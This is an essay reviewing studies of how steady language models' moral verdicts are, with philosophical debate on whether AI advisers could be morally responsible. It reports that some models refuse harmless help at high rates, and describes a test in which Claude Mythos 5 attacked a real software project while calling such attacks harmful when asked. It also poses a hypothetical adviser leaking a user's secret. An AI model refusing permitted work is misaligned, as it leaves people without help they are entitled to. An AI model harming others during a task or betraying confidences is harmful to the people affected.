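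In this experiment, a longer history mostly strengthened a preference that the models already had, and didn't make them stop applying their standards. But the questions followed a fixed script, and nobody argued with the models or kept pressing them to change their answers, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a user spent an hour pressuring an AI adviser to reveal a secret. The models were fairly recent and included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026.

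Interactive tests were rare in the earlier literature. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used fixed cases, and only two put a model in a situation that changed as it made choices.

### The same dilemma in different words

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the largest recent study of steadiness, concerns single answers. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had another model rewrite each post in eleven ways while keeping the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them had kept the conflict.

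Some of the rewritten posts had surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather. Others changed the point of view, either by dropping the forum's vocabulary or by turning "I" into "the main person". A third group added a sentence meant to influence the reader, such as a claim that everyone agreed with the narrator. Four models then assigned fault to the narrator, someone else, everyone or no one, or responded that they could not give a verdict. They made 129,156 judgements of the different versions. The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's verdict differed from its usual verdict on the original post.

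| Model | Self-disagreement on the original | Surface edits | Persuasive additions | Changed point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Self-disagreement is the share of posts on which a model failed to give the same verdict all three times it was asked, with nothing changed. It ranges from about 4 to 13 per cent, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5 per cent rate of changed verdicts after surface edits is largely within this noise. This is a little generous to the models, because three answers have more chances to disagree than the two compared for a surface edit. Even so, GPT-4.1, the steadiest model in the study, changed its verdict after a surface edit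 almost twice as often as it disagreed with itself, so trivial details seem to have made some difference to its verdicts.

Changing the point of view had a clearly larger effect, flipping nearly a quarter of verdicts. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict withstood surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Across all the rewritten versions, 58 per cent of flips changed whether the narrator was at fault at all, rather than just how the blame was shared. Verdicts that spread the blame or assigned none were the least steady, and those that blamed someone other than the narrator were the steadiest.

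Who tells a story can affect what a listener should believe about who was wrong, even though it doesn't change who was wrong. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave things out, and a careful listener allows for that. When the story is about "the main person", the listener can't tell that one of the parties is telling it. A model whose verdict changes with the narration may therefore still have a firm grasp of fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also accept that even a faithful rewriting can subtly alter how much control a person seems to have had. They did not give the different versions to human judges, so the study doesn't show that people would have been more consistent.

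One of their examples is similarly ambiguous. A man questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious, and he asked whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. In another version, he wrote "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking, and three of the four models blamed him. The sentence is some evidence about his attitude, since a man so sure of himself may well be overbearing, but it is much less clear that it should change the verdict on how he treated her.

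These excuses do not apply when only the instructions change. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8 per cent of verdicts on the original posts flipped. When they moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions, 22.5 per cent flipped. Neither change affects who was at fault. When they gave no instructions and let the models respond to the post, the figure was 55 per cent, but that is harder to interpret because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice. Two people who checked a sample of these inferences agreed with each other only 66 per cent of the time when they used all five verdicts.

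van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way a question is put matters more than the way the story is told. Their two sets of figures are not quite comparable, though. For the tests of instructions they chose posts so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. Verdicts that blamed someone else, the steadiest kind, made up a quarter of that sample but more than half of the answers in the full study. The flip rates for changed instructions would probably be lower for a typical set of posts.

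Models that reason at length before they answer were not much more consistent. On the sample used for testing instructions, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking had an overall flip rate of 19.4 per cent. Those that showed their reasoning gave less consistent verdicts on the posts where they double-checked their conclusions. This doesn't necessarily mean that double-checking does harm, since hard cases could both prompt it and produce unstable verdicts.

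All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the figures may not hold for current systems. The method is easy to reuse, and researchers could use it to find out whether the rates for changed instructions have fallen.

### Contradictions within one school of thought

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in models' answers as well as changes of verdict. They wrote four scenarios, including one in which a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three questions reflecting each of three ethical theories, which emphasise duties, consequences and virtues. They put the 36 questions to three small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They then turned the answers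 into logical formulas, with help from another AI system, and looked for conflicts between answers about the same scenario under the same theory.

The highest reported contradiction rate, 78 per cent, came from the dementia scenario under the duty-based theory, where seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent, and many combinations of model and scenario produced no conflicts.

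Some of the conflicts also look mild. In one pair of answers about the lie, Llama first said that whether it was right depended on motives and consequences, and later that it depended on long-term effects and on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as failing to align because one is about what the decision rests on and the other is about what people ought to weigh. Most listeners would probably think they make the same point. Converting loose prose into exact formulas can create contradictions that the speaker would easily explain away. A person could do that in conversation, but the models had no chance to because the study asked each question separately.

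### Changes that should make a difference

Not every change of verdict is a fault. A model that called every act wrong would be useless, even though its flip rate would be zero.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied how models respond to changes in a dilemma that often affect people's moral judgements. They began with dilemmas in which the only way to prevent some harm is to break a moral rule, such as the rule against killing or breaking the law. One variation spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with the agent's own family. They asked each model about each version 60 times, using different wordings and presenting the options in both orders, so that the effects of wording and order would largely cancel out.

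Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to choose breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people found changes of a similar size. Family ties changed people's choices most, by about 12 points, and the explicit statement of benefits changed them least, by about 8, whereas the models on average responded most to the benefits. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study kept to the rules more and responded less to context than those companies' older ones.

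These results show that models respond to features that many people consider relevant, and not just to incidental wording. They don't show that the models respond correctly, because philosophers disagree about whether someone may break a rule for her own child but not for a stranger. It is also unclear whether models should respond to the vivid descriptions, which may add no new facts about how much anyone suffers. An agent moved by them might be noticing something it had overlooked, or might just be easy to sway.

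### Steadier but not wiser

If a model's verdicts depend on the order of the options, its developers can train it to be steadier. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, did this at Google DeepMind with one small model, Gemma-4 4B. They had hoped for more, expecting that a model that learned to argue well about moral questions would also learn to judge well.

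The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no course of action could satisfy both conflicting duties in any of them. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of a particular ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded it for writing the kind of argument it had judged better.

Reversing the order of two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. The trained model also gave direct advice much more often. But its accuracy at matching fables with their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and it accepted questionable assumptions in users' questions slightly more often.

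The model also continued to side with whichever of the two people told the story, in about 45 per cent of conflicts before training and 44 per cent after. This inconsistency is more serious than sensitivity to the order of options. If Anna describes a quarrel, the model blames Ben, and if Ben describes it, the model blames Anna. A scorekeeper who heard both conversations would say that the model had to give up one of the verdicts, but Anna and Ben would each hear only one and notice nothing wrong.

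Even the gain in steadiness did not carry over to every task. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the trained model to compare arguments written by people, the order of presentation affected its preference in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training. They trained each version only once and at only one size, so larger models might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to treat any single measure of consistency as a measure of moral competence, since training can improve the measure without improving much else.

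### The case for greater competence

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar argues that language models are much closer to some parts of moral competence than most people believe. He defines this competence as having two parts. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical competence is being disposed to act as those reasons require. Someone can be good at identifying the right action but reluctant to take it, or can be inclined to do the right thing despite being bad at explaining reasons, as Huck Finn is, at least where slavery is concerned.

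Lazar's favourable evidence mostly concerns analytical competence. Part of it comes from a reanalysis of MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral cases from researchers at New York University and the company Scale AI. Philosophers had written a detailed rubric for each case, listing what a good analysis should include. Analyses by the best models scored only 60 to 70 per cent against these rubrics.

In June 2026, Lazar and his colleagues pointed out that nobody knew how to interpret that score, because the models had written analyses and no human experts had done the same. The philosophers had written rubrics, so the researchers asked the models to write rubrics too, and scored these against the philosophers' by the same method. The scores rose to as much as 89 per cent. The models' rubrics also contained fewer ambiguous criteria than the philosophers'. When the researchers removed ambiguities from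 the human rubrics, the models' original analyses scored significantly better.

This is good evidence that the low scores were due in large part to how the test worked. A person who can list nearly everything experts consider relevant to a case is not confused about what matters in it. Still, a rubric covers one case at a time. It doesn't show that a model will give a consideration the same weight in the next case, or that the considerations the model lists determine its verdicts.

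Another of Lazar's projects tested whether models can still identify what is morally relevant when irrelevant material surrounds it. In an early experiment with only twelve cases, the models' performance fell relative to people's when the researchers added such material. The researchers then built a set of 1,000 cases and compared what models identified as morally relevant with and without distractions, including a surrounding chat transcript. The answers largely matched. Lazar concludes that models can disregard the distractions, though he allows that the test may not be difficult enough to separate good models from very good ones. A very small model did perform poorly, so the test can detect at least gross failures.

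Lazar thinks that competence in single written cases is now "either solved or solvable". He sees competence across cases as the frontier and divides it into three parts. Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question. Robustness means giving the same answer when only irrelevant details change. Coherence means giving answers to relevantly different questions that make sense together. A coherent agent can change its mind, as long as it treats an apparent contradiction as something to resolve. The adviser failed to do this with Tom's secret.

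To measure coherence, Lazar's group built a hundred "ladders" of seven statements, each clearly better than the last. A ladder might describe saving larger and larger areas of forest. The models put the statements in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then had them choose between each statement and unrelated alternatives. A model that prefers saving a large forest to saving a small one should choose the large forest over, say, a new museum at least as often as it chooses the small one. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this test. A model that had not yet been trained to converse scored 10 per cent.

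So the models could pick the better of two outcomes, but their other choices did not always fit that ranking. The test measures preferences between fairly arbitrary statements rather than judgements of right and wrong. It may also understate the models' coherence, because the researchers made each comparison only 20 times, and chance would sometimes make the better option appear less popular. But it comes closer than a single dilemma does to the idea behind the sustained-use requirement, because it checks whether a whole set of judgements fits together.

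Lazar also asks whose judgements these are. A model can give different answers to the same question and still give one of them most of the time. Suppose it calls an act wrong four times out of five. If a tester asks it 15 times, the majority answer will be "wrong" more than 99 per cent of the time. Lazar suggests that the process of asking many times and combining the answers might soon amount to a fairly coherent moral agent, even though single answers still vary. But someone who asks for advice normally gets only one answer, so one time in five they would be told that the act was fine, however steady the majority is.

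### Knowing and acting

Practical competence is harder to test, because what a model says about an action may not predict whether it will take that action. In one study, Lazar's group asked models to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when helping would do no harm. They also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok also failed to distinguish between them, but it erred by helping with many harmful requests. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished between them better, though all the models refused some requests that they should have granted.

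A model that treats every rule as binding resembles a child who condemns wearing pyjamas to school as firmly as hitting. Both will often be right, because many rules deserve obedience, but neither seems to respond to what makes a rule worth obeying. Lazar attributes the models' refusals to how their developers trained them, not to a limit on what they can understand. If he is right, these models may be able to explain why a rule is absurd and still refuse to help anyone avoid it.

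In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real software project. When the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, the answer was often that it would be harmful.

A person who did the same would seem to have recognised a moral reason and ignored it, which Fischer and Ravizza would call a failure of reactivity, like Matilda's when she stays at the dance. But the model's answer to a separate question shows only that it could recognise the harm when somebody raised it. The harm may have played no part in its decision during the task. If so, the model needs to notice harm more reliably, whereas a model that notices harm and goes ahead anyway needs to give it more weight.

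A model's choice can also differ from its judgement without revealing a lack of practical competence. In the healthcare study, the models considered patients just as responsible for their unhealthy behaviour as people did. But most people in an earlier survey gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed their own health, whereas most models chose at random and said it would be unfair to decide based on the other patient's behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues examined the explanations of five models in 279 cases where a model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97 per cent of them, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility and gave fairness as its reason for setting it aside.

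These models chose in line with a second moral judgement that they were willing to state, and many doctors would agree with it. Claude Mythos 5 has no such defence if it calls an attack harmful and has no reason that outweighs the harm. However, the kidney decisions were only answers on a questionnaire, so they can't show how the models would behave if they controlled a real waiting list. A model could answer 59 questions about harm correctly and still do harm when it had the chance. To measure practical competence, a tester would need to observe a series of actions that the model took while working towards some other goal, without being asked what was right.

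## Would an AI system that met the standard be morally responsible?

Suppose an AI system, perhaps the adviser, passed every test of this kind. It would judge unfamiliar cases sensibly, act on the reasons it gives even when nobody has raised a moral question, and continue to do so for as long as anyone watched. It would have both the ability and the record that the sustained-use requirement might call for. It would still not be responsible if responsibility also requires something it lacks despite that record, such as feelings or commitments that are really its own.

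### Four capacities and no feelings

Semler argues that a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons, and understand morality. On this view, none of these four capacities requires phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it feels like to be that being.

Intentional action depends on beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this normally doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing.

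Moral concepts are harder for an AI system, because some seem to be about feelings. Semler replies that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when someone else is hurt. An agent that had never felt pain could know that those who feel it want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and that it changes what people do and how. Some philosophers think nobody can fully grasp wrongness without moral emotions, just as a blind person cannot fully grasp redness. But a blind person still has the concept of red, and can learn that people find blue calming or work out why red suggests anger.

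Responding to moral reasons means recognising them and acting on them. Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must also "feel the pull" of those reasons. Semler accepts that feelings often help people to act well, but points out that they can also mislead, and that people sometimes decide correctly when their feelings pull equally in both directions.

Moral understanding goes further than this because it involves seeing how reasons are connected. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving an explanation in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. These are all abilities to reason. Véliz thinks that an agent must have experienced some pleasure and pain to understand why they matter. Semler answers that someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one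 matters, and that we excuse a man too easily if we say he can't understand how women are treated at work because he isn't a woman.

These examples all involve conscious people, as Semler admits, so they don't show that an agent with no experience at all could understand morality. Semler therefore concludes only that those who think consciousness is necessary have to explain why. Some of them can do so by appealing to guilt. If guilt has to hurt, an adviser without feelings could not give Tom the guilty acknowledgement that Macnamara takes to be the typical aim of resentment, even if it admitted the betrayal, apologised and tried to repair the damage. Tom might reasonably care more about the repair, but a theory that makes guilt essential to being a fit target of blame would exclude the adviser however well it used moral concepts.

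### Wrong acts with nobody to blame

An agent might have only some of these capacities. In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, which can do wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, which can also be accountable for the wrong they do. A deontic agent needs only the capacity for intentional action and some moral concepts. A responsible agent must be able to understand moral reasons and respond to them. A child who punches a classmate does something wrong, but may not understand enough to be accountable for it.

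In support, Semler gives the example of a man who is coerced into stealing a coworker's dog. The man has done wrong, but he is not to blame. If a single act can be wrong without being blameworthy, there could be an agent whose wrong acts are all blameless. One might object that the theft counts as wrong only because the thief is usually a responsible person. Semler replies that it would be strange if doing wrong required a more sophisticated ability that the agent wasn't using.

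This distinction matters for AI because of responsibility gaps. According to Semler, Christian List defines a gap as a case where an agent that isn't morally responsible does something a normal human would have been responsible for, and nobody else is fully responsible for it. If a giraffe carried off a bank's money, there would be no theft, since giraffes have no idea of stealing, though the manager who put the giraffe in charge of security would have done wrong. A system with moral concepts but little understanding is more troubling, because it could betray Tom without anyone being to blame for the betrayal. The company might be to blame only for the separate wrong of giving the system access to confidences.

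An adviser with the flawless series we are imagining would seem to have the understanding Hills describes. By Semler's demanding standard, Huck Finn deserves no praise for helping Jim escape, because he responds to the right reasons without understanding them. The adviser can explain exactly why keeping a confidence matters, so it might deserve praise more than Huck does.

### Why Semler thought AI systems fell short

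In January 2025 Semler denied that any existing AI system was a moral agent of either kind, partly because, Semler argued, they had no beliefs or desires and so could not act intentionally. Semler uses Daniel Dennett's view that a thing has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Semler thought this was not true of ChatGPT, since a small change of wording could change what it appeared to believe. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object at the start and answers accordingly, but a chatbot doesn't. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

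On a rival view, beliefs are internal representations of the world. In discussing this view, Semler cited models that had learned that A is B but could not infer that B is A, and models whose accuracy at multiplication fell from nearly perfect to zero as the numbers got longer. The thesis used similar failures at planning and multi-step reasoning as evidence that AI systems lacked moral understanding. Some of these failures involved o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering.

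Most of this evidence is now out of date. Current models do long calculations, use tools and carry out plans with many steps, so the old failures are no reason to think that AI systems in general can't reason. Lazar's results indicate that their moral analysis is also much better than the thesis suggests. The evidence of instability is less dated, because in more recent studies some models still change their verdicts when only the instructions change. But we are supposing that the adviser is stable. Dennett's test then counts in its favour, because the simplest way to predict what the adviser will do with the next secret is to assume that it believes betrayal is wrong and wants to avoid it.

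Semler also thought that a genuine agent must keep learning after its training ends. AlphaZero, a chess program, would keep breaking any rule that officials introduced after its training, no matter how many games it lost as a result. Many AI systems now keep notes between conversations, which partly answers this objection. Requiring continued learning also seems too strong a condition for responsibility, since H.M. kept his moral standards despite his amnesia.

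One of Semler's arguments rests on how developers train chatbots, not on test scores. Part of this training uses human feedback. People rank possible answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Semler concludes that the chatbot is tracking human preferences rather than what makes an answer right. If the people ranking answers had preferred sexist ones, the chatbot would have given those. Semler compares the chatbot to a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

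Better scores would not answer this objection, since an agent that cared only about approval could earn them too. But the comparison with the man is questionable. He holds back now because of how his audience would probably react, and he would tell the joke if the women left. Training on rankings means that different feedback would have produced a different chatbot. Similarly, Huck would have had different views about slavery if he had grown up elsewhere, but this doesn't show that he helps Jim to please anyone.

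To find out whether the adviser is like the man with the joke, a tester would have to keep its training the same and change who would approve of its conduct. If it kept Tom's secret even when its instructions and everyone in the conversation favoured disclosure, it might still be doing what absent raters would have liked. But if it followed the moral considerations even where the raters were known to have got them wrong, approval would explain very little of its conduct.

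Semler anticipates the reply that children also learn morality through praise and scolding, and answers that children later become able to reflect critically on what they have learned, whereas pattern recognition and feedback do not seem to give AI systems this ability. If so, the adviser could not exist. But this claim about AI systems is a prediction about what training can produce, and a system that found real mistakes in its own moral guidelines would be good evidence against it.

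### Commitments of its own

Keshet thinks that language models cannot have the commitments that responsibility requires, however good their judgement becomes. On this view, an agent can commit itself only if its thoughts mean something to the agent itself. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality and contrasts it with a thermometer's reading of 22°C, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but hasn't made a mistake.

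Keshet argues that a language model's words are also meaningful only to others, because the model picks each piece of text at random from those it predicts are likely, which does not count as choosing. The same applies to models that reason at length before answering, since they produce their reasoning in the same way. Keshet gives the example of a model that says people ought to keep their promises and later justifies breaking them, "without any capacity to reconcile these outputs".

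Suppose instead that the adviser keeps and repairs its commitments, and has a record of what it has told people. It passes on Tom's secret, and Tom reminds it of what it said about Maya's. It admits that it betrayed him, tells him who now knows, and asks that person to keep quiet. The next week a manager asks it for another employee's secret as part of a task. It refuses, although this means it can't finish the task. The adviser has noticed a conflict, decided which of its judgements to keep, and given up a task to act on it.

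Keshet could still say that none of this means anything to the adviser. In reply to philosophers who define mental states by what they do, Keshet says that the right pattern of inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states are meaningful for it. No series of exchanges could refute this. But then the argument depends entirely on whether a machine can have intrinsic intentionality. Whether a model contradicts itself about promises makes no difference, because a model that never did so would fail in the same way.

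A description of how the model generates text doesn't settle whether it could be morally responsible. Semler quotes Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner's warning against denying that something has an ability just because we can describe it in more basic terms. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. Keshet is right that random selection isn't choice, but it doesn't rule out choice, because a system could pick its wording partly at random and still reach the same verdict every time.

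### Giving one's word

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine can't tell anyone anything. If they are right, the adviser didn't tell Tom it was sorry, though most people would say it did. They share Brandom's view that an assertion is a commitment, and since they believe machines can't be responsible, they conclude that machines can't make assertions. On their view, a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a human vouches for it.

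AI systems have been compared with Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. We can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as we can learn the temperature from a thermometer. But the parrot hasn't committed itself to anything, such as the claim that the object isn't green.

This argument can't show that the adviser isn't responsible, because it assumes that no machine is. Sparrow and Flenady say that readers can accept that assumption for whatever reason they like. They accept it themselves because they think a responsible agent must be one that could conceivably feel remorse, and that we distinguish remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by people's faces, voices and bodies. They see no way to make sense of that distinction for something that looks like a filing cabinet.

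The adviser's conduct might give it some. If Leslie apologised to Daphne in a letter, Daphne would judge Leslie's sincerity largely by how she behaved over the following months. An adviser that merely found complaints inconvenient might conceal its disclosures better, whereas one that regretted the disclosures would stop making them. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that Daphne understands the letter only because she already knows what remorse looks like in people. That may be how humans learn what remorse is, but it doesn't follow that only something with a face could have it.

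Sparrow and Flenady mention in a footnote that meaning what one says may require being willing to act on it, a condition that doesn't depend on having a face. Brandom describes a two-year-old who says the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave, and so doesn't really grasp what she has said. Sparrow and Flenady allow that ChatGPT could sometimes report that a red thing can't also be green, but point out that it couldn't stop at a red light. A system that drives a car can stop at one, and the adviser acted on its apology when it refused the manager's request. The adviser therefore meets this condition, so if it can't give its word, that must be because it can't feel remorse or suffer punishment.

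### Standing that others confer

Another view, which Fenoglio (2026) defends in *Asymmetric Communication*, is that responsibility is a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another, rather than an ability. People decide whether a language model's output is correct, and they answer for acting on it. A more capable model would not change this. Fenoglio concludes that no behaviour could prove that a system has the standing of a responsible agent, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it that standing.

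This might be true of some kinds of professional responsibility. A doctor who loses her licence knows as much medicine as she did the day before, but she can no longer sign prescriptions. It is less convincing for moral responsibility. A town that tried and fined a pig would not make it blameworthy. And Jim could still have made Huck a promise, and wronged him by breaking it, even if everyone in Huck's town had refused to accept that Jim could give his word. Fenoglio could say that a community should confer standing only on agents that are fit for it. But then we need to know what makes an agent fit, and competent use of moral concepts is an obvious candidate.

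List has proposed an institution that could hold AI systems responsible in a practical sense. He compares them with corporations, which he thinks have beliefs and aims distinct from their members'. He is concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own, such as driverless cars and some medical and military systems. In a passage quoted in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges 2024), he suggests that such systems could be backed by assets or insurance, so that a system or its legal representatives would have to pay fines and compensation for any harm. This could ensure that Tom received some money, but it wouldn't show that the adviser had wronged him, since insurers also pay when no one has done wrong, as with storm damage.

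### Blaming a system that may not be blameworthy

Altehenger and Menges think that List makes an important omission by leaving out blame. They argue that we have some reason to blame AI systems if doing so still serves enough of blame's useful functions, though other reasons might outweigh it. These systems need only represent how things are, have goals, and act on both. Toddlers and many animals can do this, so the standard is far lower than Semler's. But Altehenger and Menges distinguish whether it makes sense to blame a system from whether the system is blameworthy, and allow that the answers may differ.

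They don't think retribution is a good reason to blame AI systems. They deny that harming the guilty is good in itself, and they doubt that blame would harm a system that has no painful experiences and no desire to avoid criticism. They think a more promising reason is that blame can change how its target behaves in future.

Blame can do this only if it affects something that lasts. If Tom rebukes the adviser, it may be more careful for the rest of the conversation, but it will be unchanged for the next user unless it stores the rebuke or its developers train it further. Even this modest reason for blaming AI systems therefore requires some continuity over time, though not competence with moral concepts, since a scolding can teach a dog not to steal food. Competence would make the adviser much easier to correct, because it could infer from one complaint about Tom's secret how to treat other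 people's secrets.

Dane Gogoshin proposes another lower standard in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Frontiers in Robotics and AI, 2021). Gogoshin argues that our actual practices of holding people responsible reflect and encourage a fairly simple kind of moral agency, which some robots could have. On this view, a robot that followed moral rules could be responsible enough to belong to the moral community. Parents and employers are often satisfied if people obey the rules, but a rule to keep confidences doesn't tell a robot what to do when the secret is that a child is in danger. If the robot stayed silent and the child came to harm, people would want to know whether it could have recognised the exception, which depends on what it understood.

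### Which adviser?

So far we have treated the adviser as a single agent. A person talking to a language model is talking to one instance, a running copy that handles one conversation or task. Many instances can run at once, all using the same model, whose settings its developers fixed in training. Companies also build models into larger systems, which add instructions and sometimes a memory that several instances share. The series of judgements that has to meet the standard might belong to the instance, the model, or the whole system.

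Semler considers a suggestion by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein that each session with a chatbot produces a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Semler finds it implausible that a prompt could turn something that isn't an agent into one, and thinks inventing a new set of beliefs for every conversation explains little. Semler also doubts that a model could be a moral agent by itself. A crowd isn't a group agent unless it is organised in the right way, and a model may likewise need further training and a suitable role before it qualifies.

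The objection about inventing beliefs is weaker if the model is stable. If every instance starts with the same good grasp of betrayal, we can explain them all the same way. Each would be much like Suzie Instant, who is new but already has all her abilities.

Suppose the two judgements about Maya and Tom came from different instances, and the instance that passed on Tom's secret had no access to the conversation about Maya's secret.

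| If the agent is... | Did it contradict itself? | What can Tom complain about? |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | No. Two agents disagreed. | The disclosure |
| The model | Yes, but it could not compare the two conversations. | The disclosure, but hardly the inconsistency |
| The system with its memory | Yes, if both instances were part of it. | The disclosure, and also the inconsistency if the second instance could read about the first |

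If each instance is a separate agent, the one that protected Maya's secret isn't to blame for anything, and the other can't fairly be accused of breaking its word, though it may still have betrayed Tom. To find out whether the second instance understood betrayal, a tester could restore its conversation to the moment before the disclosure and ask it about Maya's secret.

If the model is the agent, it did give both verdicts. But if it judges a million confidences a day and gets one in ten thousand wrong, it will make about a hundred mistakes a day that conflict with its other judgements, and no single conversation includes them all. Tom can point out the conflict that concerns him, but only to one instance of the model. The developers could collect such complaints and retrain the model, but then the developers, not the model, would be reconciling its judgements.

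The system together with its memory is the best candidate for an agent that keeps commitments. If both instances worked for Tom's employer and could read the same notes, the second was much like a committee that meets in March with its January minutes available, and Tom could fairly ask why it had ignored the notes. If the employer had never provided shared notes, he should complain to the employer about the inconsistency. If the instances worked for different firms, with different instructions, they were separate advisers even though they had the same training.

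A person who breaks a promise by telling a secret uses the same brain to understand betrayal, remember the promise and tell the secret. In an AI system, the understanding may depend on the model, the telling on the instance, and the remembering on stored memory. Good judgments about promises in a million separate conversations could therefore be excellent evidence that a model understands promises, but they wouldn't show that any system built on it has ever kept one.

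### Praise and blame for one response

A manager asks a newly started AI adviser with no stored memory for Maya's secret. The adviser refuses, explains that Maya spoke in confidence and has a lot to lose, and the conversation ends. Does the adviser deserve praise?

On the constitutive reading, an instance of an AI model that refuses to betray a confidence deserves praise only if it has a record of competent moral judgement, so a new instance would deserve none. If the model's record counts instead, a new version would deserve no praise for refusing on the day of its release, even if it understood confidences better than the version it replaced. And if that record included answers to the developers' test questions, a company could make its system responsible by having it answer enough of them overnight.

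The capacity reading allows praise for this one refusal, and would equally allow blame if the adviser had told the manager the secret. For either, the adviser must have been able to recognise and act on the reasons for silence at the time, and must meet any other condition on responsibility. Véliz and Keshet would say it does not meet all of these conditions. But their objections concern what the adviser can feel or mean, so a longer history of using moral concepts would not answer them.

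On the evidential reading, observers should not decide on the basis of the refusal alone. Unlike with a person, they can rerun the same conversation from just before the reply. If the adviser refuses in only 60 out of 100 identical runs, its refusal owed a good deal to luck. By varying the details as well, they could collect hundreds of answers in an hour. Suzie Instant's neighbours can question her too, but she will remember each question when she hears the next, and they can't return her to the state she was in just before she mocked the stranger.
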